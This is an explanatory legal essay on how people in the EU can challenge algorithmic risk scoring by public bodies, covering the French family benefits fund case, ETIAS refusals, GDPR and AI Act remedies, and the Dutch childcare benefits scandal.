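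The claim of direct discrimination concerns the variables in the model. The fund says it needs information such as household composition to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use, but object to the same information raising someone's risk score. They point to the model's odds ratios, the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the estimated odds of an error. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises an estimated probability of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to about 14 per cent (odds of 1.5 to 9). The claimants argue that a ratio above 1 for a protected characteristic proves direct discrimination, even without statistics on who was checked.

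That argument is easy to test, but it works only for variables that are protected characteristics or inseparable from them. Receiving an allowance for a disabled child comes close to meeting that condition. Being unemployed may not, in which case a claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination, which the fund can justify more easily.

The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority that combats discrimination, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Defender confirmed serious discrimination by the algorithm. The opinion does not bind the court, but it should carry more weight than either side's brief because the Defender is not a party to the case.

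#### A model that changed during the case

The code that the fund released on 15 January 2026 is for a new model, in use since that month. The model uses two years of data. One part scores the months before the fund began using external monthly income data, another scores the months since, and the model then combines the two scores. The release includes the coefficients, so outsiders can see how much each variable counts.

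However, the claimants are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when the fund was using its 2018 model. They asked for that model's code on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when they filed their brief. According to their brief, the fund had argued on 20 January that the code of the current version should stay secret, without mentioning that it had published the new model's code five days earlier.

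An authority could escape review indefinitely if it replaced its model each time a case neared judgment. French procedure offers a way to prevent this, which the claimants use as a fallback argument in their brief. Under a 2021 Conseil d'État ruling, a court first examines whether a general measure was lawful when the authority adopted it. If it was, the court can still repeal the measure if a change in circumstances has since made it unlawful. The claimants can therefore challenge the old model and the new one in the same case, and the internal study helps them because it covers both.

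#### Has the court decided?

La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appeared to be public by early December. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, so that the answer would apply throughout the EU. As a court of last instance, the Conseil d'État must refer a question of EU law that it needs answered, unless the Court of Justice has already answered it or the answer is obvious. It seems neither settled nor obvious whether choosing someone for a benefit check can be a "similarly significant" effect. A reference would delay the result, probably by more than a year, but a court in Ms A's country would then know how to treat her place on the list.

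### Who reviews what when several authorities contribute?

Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), travellers who don't need a visa, such as British or Brazilian tourists, will have to apply for authorisation before visiting 30 European countries. An agency, a national authority and several other states may all contribute to one refusal, whereas CNAF is a single body answering to a single court.

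ETIAS has not started. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), published in February, still gave the last quarter of 2026 as the launch date. The official website later dropped that date, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026). The Commission then said it had postponed the system and had not set a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

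#### From application to refusal

Under Regulation 2018/1240, the central system first compares each application with EU databases, which contain information such as earlier visa applications, police and border alerts, entries and exits, and criminal convictions. It also compares the application with a watchlist and with screening rules. These rules are a form of profiling that combines characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation into indicators of security, migration or health risks.

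If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If something matches, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, have 12 hours to check whether the match concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are unsure, the file goes to the national unit of one Member State, usually the state that supplied the matching data.

The national unit decides, but it must refuse after some matches, such as an alert refusing the person entry. A match with a risk indicator does not require refusal, and the Regulation forbids the unit to decide automatically on that basis. An official must assess the individual risk. If other states supplied matching data, the unit consults them and must refuse if any of them gives a negative opinion.

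#### From refusal to court

The applicant may appeal in the state that refused the authorisation, under that state's law. In a visa case, *El Hassani* (2017), the Court of Justice held that Article 47 requires an appeal to reach a court at some stage, and the same should apply to a refused authorisation. But that court may not be able to review everything that led to the refusal.

| Contribution | Who is responsible | Where the applicant can contest it |
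|---|---|---|
| Refusal | National unit of the deciding state | Appeal in that state |
| Alert in the Schengen Information System | State that entered it | A court or other competent authority in any Member State that uses the system |
| Negative opinion | Consulted state | Probably the courts of that state |
| Risk indicator | ETIAS Central Unit | EU courts, usually after a reference from a national court |

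The third row follows the reasoning in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, in which the Court of Justice left the merits of another state's visa objection to that state's courts. An applicant might therefore need a lawyer in Portugal to contest the refusal and another in Hungary to contest the opinion behind it. This satisfies the principle in *Otis*, because some court can review each finding. But it is doubtful that a tourist has an effective remedy, since the planned travel dates will have passed long before the second court rules.

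An indicator adopted by an EU body is the most difficult to challenge. Only the Court of Justice and the General Court, the EU's lower court, may declare an act of an EU body invalid. To bring a case there directly, an applicant would have to know that the indicator existed and show that it concerned her directly and individually. A national judge who suspects that an indicator discriminates can ask the Court of Justice to rule on its validity, but would need to see it first. *Ligue des droits humains* supports the judge's right to see it, because the Court held there that judges must be able to examine the criteria used to screen air passengers.

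An applicant may be able to overturn a refusal without contesting the indicator. Suppose a Brazilian student wants to visit Lisbon, and her age range, home city and occupation match a migration indicator. If the Portuguese unit refuses her and its file contains the match but no assessment of her own circumstances, the unit has broken the rule against automatic decisions. A Portuguese court could annul the refusal for that reason without asking any other court about the indicator.

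## What redress can an affected person obtain?

Suppose Ms A's payslips match her declarations, so the office had always paid her the right amount, but an official suspended her benefit of €450 a month from 1 July because of her score. She wants her payments back, compensation for the trouble, and an end to the scoring. No single body can normally give her all three, so she will need more than one procedure.

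National law sets most of the time limits and costs. EU law requires only that the rules for claims based on EU rights be no less favourable than those for similar national claims, and that they not make those rights practically impossible or excessively difficult to use. Ms A would have one month to object to the suspension in Germany and six weeks in the Netherlands. German social courts charge benefit recipients no fees, whereas a Dutch court would charge her a modest fee. If she waits for an explanation of the score before objecting, the suspension may become final even though it was wrong. She should therefore object first and add her arguments later.

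### Getting the payments back

Internal review is usually the cheapest route, and in many countries Ms A must use it before she can sue. The reviewer can normally reconsider both the facts and the law and can restart the payments at once. But the reviewer works for the same office and may see the same score. Ms A should send her payslips and ask which document shows an overpayment.

A review followed by a court case can take many months. Interim relief, a temporary court order, can keep payments going until the case is decided. Under *Factortame* (1990), national courts must be able to grant it in disputes about EU rights. In France, a judge can suspend an administrative decision if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about the decision's legality. Losing the income she lives on should make Ms A's case urgent, and a letter that cites only a score should raise serious doubt. The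 order would not settle the dispute, and she might have to repay the money if she lost.

If the court annuls the suspension, the office must normally pay the arrears. By the end of February these would come to eight payments, or €3,600.

### What if the office repeats the decision?

If a court annuls the suspension solely because the letter did not give proper reasons, the office can then examine the file, write a better letter and suspend the benefit again. Critics can fairly question what Ms A gains from such an annulment.

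If the payroll records show no overpayment, the office cannot honestly give better reasons for its decision, so the annulment should end the matter. If the office had a choice, for example between suspending the benefit and recovering the money in instalments, it must now make that choice, and may choose differently. If the records do show an overpayment and the statute leaves no choice, Ms A gains little beyond time, figures she can check, and perhaps her legal costs.

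Some national rules let a decision keep its effect despite a defect. A German court will not annul a benefits decision for a formal defect that obviously did not affect the outcome, though a missing hearing is not excused. A Dutch court can annul a decision but leave its legal effects in place. Both rules avoid pointless repetition, but they can let a wrong decision stand if the court assumes that the score must have been right. Ms A should therefore ask the court to rule on her entitlement as well as on the letter, so that the office cannot simply start again.

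Even if the person proved that the scoring was unlawful, a court might still admit the payroll records. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156*, the Court of Justice held in *NTH Haustechnik* (2026), a dispute between a company and its employee, that national courts may use evidence that a party obtained in breach of data protection rights.

### A data protection complaint

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, Ms A can complain to the data protection authority, usually without a lawyer or a fee. The authority can order the office to correct her data or stop scoring people unlawfully, but it cannot restore her benefit. Article 78 lets her sue the authority if it rejects her complaint or tells her nothing about its progress for three months. Article 79 lets her take the office to court over its processing of her data.

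A data protection authority that finds an infringement must respond appropriately to remedy it, according to a summary of case C-768/21 by the EDPS (2024), which supervises the EU's own institutions. The authority need not impose a fine, and it may do nothing further if the office at fault has already put things right. It cannot refuse complaints merely because a person makes many of them. The National Law Review describes a case in which the Austrian authority refused to deal with someone who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court of Justice required proof of abusive intent as well as a large number of complaints.

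Ms A may want to complain while her court case is still running. Case C-414/24, decided on 18 June 2026, concerned an Austrian doctor who wanted a rating platform to delete her data. She sued the platform in November 2017 and complained to the data protection authority in July 2018. The authority rejected her complaint because a court was already dealing with the same question.

The Court of Justice held that a data protection authority may not reject a complaint solely because the person has also gone to court, while the court's decision is not yet final. According to Fritz and Duschnig (2026), in *Parallel, not exclusive*, the Court saw a danger that a national court might dismiss the claim on procedural grounds after the time limit for complaining had expired, and then nobody would ever decide whether the platform in the case had to delete the data. The ruling builds on C-132/21, in which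 the Court let people pursue a complaint and a court claim at the same time but left Member States to coordinate the two (Taylor Wessing, 2023).

The authority may instead pause the complaint until the court case ends. This avoids contradictory decisions, but a two-year pause would do little for someone whose office scores her every month. Fritz and Duschnig also doubt that Austrian law currently provides for such a pause, so the Austrian authority may have to decide while the court case is still running and could disagree with the court.

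The doctor's two claims were about the same thing, whereas Ms A's appeal concerns her benefit and her complaint concerns the scoring. The authority would therefore have even less reason to reject her complaint.

### Damages

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation for material and non-material damage caused by an infringement. If Ms A's landlord charged her €80 because she missed the rent, the charge is material damage. Distress or loss of control over her data is non-material damage, and the Court of Justice has developed the conditions for compensating it case by case.

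| Judgment | What happened | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Österreichische Post* (2023) | Austria's postal company used an algorithm to infer people's party sympathies, and one man was offended by his result | An infringement alone is not enough, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness |
| *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) | Hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax authority | A well-founded fear of misuse can be damage |
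| *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024) | Shop staff gave a customer's documents to someone else, who returned them within about half an hour without having read the data | A purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage |
| *Patērētāju tiesību aizsardzības centrs* (2024) | A Latvian authority imitated a journalist in a video without his consent | An apology can be sufficient if it fully makes good the damage |

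Compensation under Article 82 covers the loss and is not meant to punish, so Ms A would not receive more just because the office had behaved especially badly. National courts set the amount.

The Court extended this line of case law on 19 March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24). According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, pointing to reports that he routinely did this to many companies to claim compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000.

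In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU ruled that a person can claim damages when a company wrongfully refuses them access to their data, even though refusing access is not itself data processing. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, the damage can consist of losing control over one's data or being uncertain whether someone has processed them. The person must prove that they actually suffered the damage, and gets nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause. A company may refuse even a first request for access if it proves that the person made the request only to create a claim for compensation.

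Ms A is in a much better position than the newsletter subscriber. She had to give the office her data to receive income support, and she has an obvious reason to ask about the score. If the office unlawfully refused her request, she could claim compensation for the months she did not know what it had done with her data. She would still have to show how the uncertainty affected her, and I expect any award would be modest.

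A pending change to the GDPR might weaken that position. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Naranjo and Day (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, expect the changes to make access harder. An office could refuse Ms A's request by arguing that she only wants evidence for her benefits appeal. She could reply that challenging an unlawful score is a way of protecting her data.

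An affected person would sue the public body rather than the official. In June 2026, Advocate General Norkus, who advises the Court of Justice, said that states may exempt people acting for public bodies from personal liability under Article 82, as long as the rules identify a body the claimant can sue instead. The opinion, which Lexxion summarises, does not bind the Court.

State liability is a separate claim and is harder to establish. Under *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), the breached rule of EU law must be meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the damage. Article 82 of the GDPR does not require the breach to be sufficiently serious. State liability matters more where the fault lies in national legislation, or with a court of last instance that manifestly ignored EU law.

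### Could Ms A sue the supplier?

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

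The directive's withdrawal left fault-based claims to national law, so Ms A would generally have to prove what the supplier did wrong and how it led to her loss. However, the directive would probably have helped her less than its supporters hoped, because its recitals excluded harm from a human decision for which an AI system had only supplied information or advice. The supplier could have cited the official's signature as evidence that a human made the decision, and Ms A would have had to argue that the official decided nothing.

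The other part of the Commission's plan, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a lost benefit or discrimination as such. Ms A could use it to claim for clinical depression caused by a defective model, but not to recover her €3,600.

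### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Complainants need not show that the breach harmed them, so a journalist or a supplier's competitor could complain too.

The right to complain under Article 85 is weaker than the one in the GDPR. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an investigation, a decision or a court action if the authority does nothing. The authority could make the supplier correct the model or take it off the market. That might protect all 10,000 recipients from future errors, but it would not reverse Ms A's suspension.

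Article 85 has formally applied since August 2026. For now, people can use it to complain about prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A complaint that nobody properly oversees the benefits model would fail until the high-risk rules apply, and possibly until August 2030 if the model is old.

### Equality bodies, ombudsmen and Strasbourg

An equality body can investigate the 15 points for single parents and help Ms A bring a claim. Two 2024 EU directives, which Member States had to implement by 19 June 2026, require these bodies to have enough resources and a right to act in court. But the directives apply only where existing EU equality law does, and that law might not prohibit sex discrimination in a general income-support scheme. Many national equality bodies have wider mandates, so Ms A should ask whether hers can take her case.

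A complaint to an ombudsman is usually free and can cover unfairness that is not illegal. The ombudsman may also notice the same fault in many complaints. In most countries the authority can reject the ombudsman's recommendations, and a complaint does not normally extend the time limit for going to court.

If the national courts do not give her redress, Ms A can apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of the final decision. Applying is free, but a judgment may take years. The Court cannot annul the suspension, but it can award her money if it finds a violation. Where the problem is systemic, as in *Yalçınkaya*, it can also tell the state to take general measures.

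### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

All these routes depend on someone using them. Suppose Ms A's office suspended payments to all 500 people on its list, including the 400 whom it had paid correctly, and that 40 of those 400 appealed and won. If the other 360 were each due €450 a month, the office would go on withholding €162,000 a month from them, despite having lost every case. The same thing happened in the Netherlands on a much larger scale.

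From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other unlawful processing of nationality data.

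The model was only one reason that parents came under suspicion. Investigators also distrusted a childcare agency and treated its customers as a group. In either case, the worst harm came from how the tax administration then recovered money. If a parent had received €10,000 for a year and could not prove that they had paid the last €100 of their own contribution, the administration could reclaim all €10,000. It also refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. A model that ignored nationality would have selected families less unfairly, but the all-or-nothing rule that ruined them would have remained in place.

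#### Why the courts did not stop it

For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the legislation required full repayment. Lower courts largely followed this interpretation, so a parent who proved that the consequences were disproportionate could still lose. The Council of State changed its interpretation in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had kept the strict one too long.

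The tax administration also gave courts incomplete files, so cases often looked to judges like routine disputes about receipts. Judges saw one family at a time and could not tell how the tax administration had selected it or how many others it was treating the same way. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman identified a pattern in the cases of 232 families and recommended compensation, but could not make the government pay. Only a parliamentary inquiry established the full scale, and the government resigned in January 2021.

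#### What the parents received

The official figures run to the end of 2025. Most come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to the lower house of parliament. The number of registrations comes from a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications service.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who registered for the scheme | about 69,500 |
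| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Compensation from the basic scheme and full assessments | just over €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the recovery operation | about €6.9 billion |
| Court orders to decide by a set date | 17,937 |
| Court-ordered dates missed | 14,083 |

The total also includes debt relief and other help for families, so administrative costs explain only part of the difference between the two sums. The last two rows are more troubling because they show that parents had to go back to court to get an answer from the body the state had created to compensate them. That body then missed nearly four in five of the deadlines judges set.

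Victims receive at least €30,000, a flat sum meant to spare them a long argument over proof. But the last regular assessments were not finished until eight years after the Ombudsman's report, and the first, quick check wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims.

Many parents also seem to have received compensation wrongly. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry is not reclaiming the money. If the sources are right, there could be fewer than 24,000 actual victims, and the wrong approvals delayed help for them. A flat payment is still defensible, because assessing each case carefully would have made people wait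 even longer, but the state needed a more reliable first check.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more. By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675. The government had aimed to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In an October letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the responsible minister wrote that this target was under pressure. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

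Parents can sue the state instead. District courts in Overijssel and Rotterdam found it liable to some of them. De Vries (2023), then the minister in charge, replied that the recovery scheme was more generous because it also covered lawful but harsh decisions. In court, parents must prove that the state's conduct caused their losses, according to a later ministerial answer in Officiële bekendmakingen. After years of debt, it can be hard to prove that a divorce or a lost job resulted from a particular demand for repayment.

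In November 2026 The Hague District Court went further and held the state liable to the children of one such parent. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the tax administration had reclaimed or withheld large sums over eight years. The court found the family's severe hardship foreseeable and ruled that the state should have considered the children's interests. It called the case exceptional, said other children could not automatically rely on the ruling, and has not yet determined the damage.

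### Can groups do better?

A collective action can challenge the system itself. The SyRI case removed the legal basis for a whole scoring programme, and the organisations suing the French family benefits fund want the same result.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets Ms A authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, and to claim damages where national law permits. Member States may also let such organisations complain and go to court without anyone's authorisation, but not claim damages. The EU's directive on representative actions now covers the AI Act but offers her less, because it protects consumers against traders and a benefits office is not acting as a trader.

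Collective actions are better at stopping a practice than at calculating what each person lost. The 400 people in Ms A's position would have different benefits, debts and rents. A good judgment or settlement would therefore require the office to reopen every affected file without waiting for appeals, repay the arrears at once and leave only unusual losses for individual claims. Without that requirement, the office could stop using the model and still keep the money it owed to everyone who had not appealed.

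### Authorities that protect fundamental rights

Public bodies may be able to find a pattern of violations before thousands of people have to sue. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can access the documents that the Act requires for listed high-risk systems if they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether a violation has occurred, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

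This could give an equality body the error rates for women and men and a way to check them, both of which Ms A lacks. But Article 77 gives it no power to annul decisions or award compensation. It will also have little to request until the high-risk rules apply.

These bodies also need people who know what to ask for. In September 2026 the Council of Europe presented a method for assessing algorithmic discrimination. *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (Council of Europe, 2026) describes its steps: identify the systems involved in a case, gather the necessary information, assess it legally and technically, and look for possible remedies. Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou wrote the method as part of a two-year project co-funded by the EU, in which equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal took part.

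The first step alone could have helped in the Dutch scandal, where parents and judges argued about receipts without knowing that a model might have selected the family. In Ms A's case, an equality body using the method would ask for the figures on everyone the office flagged, not only for her file. The method gives the body no new right to those figures, so until Article 77 has practical effect, the body will depend on its powers under national law.
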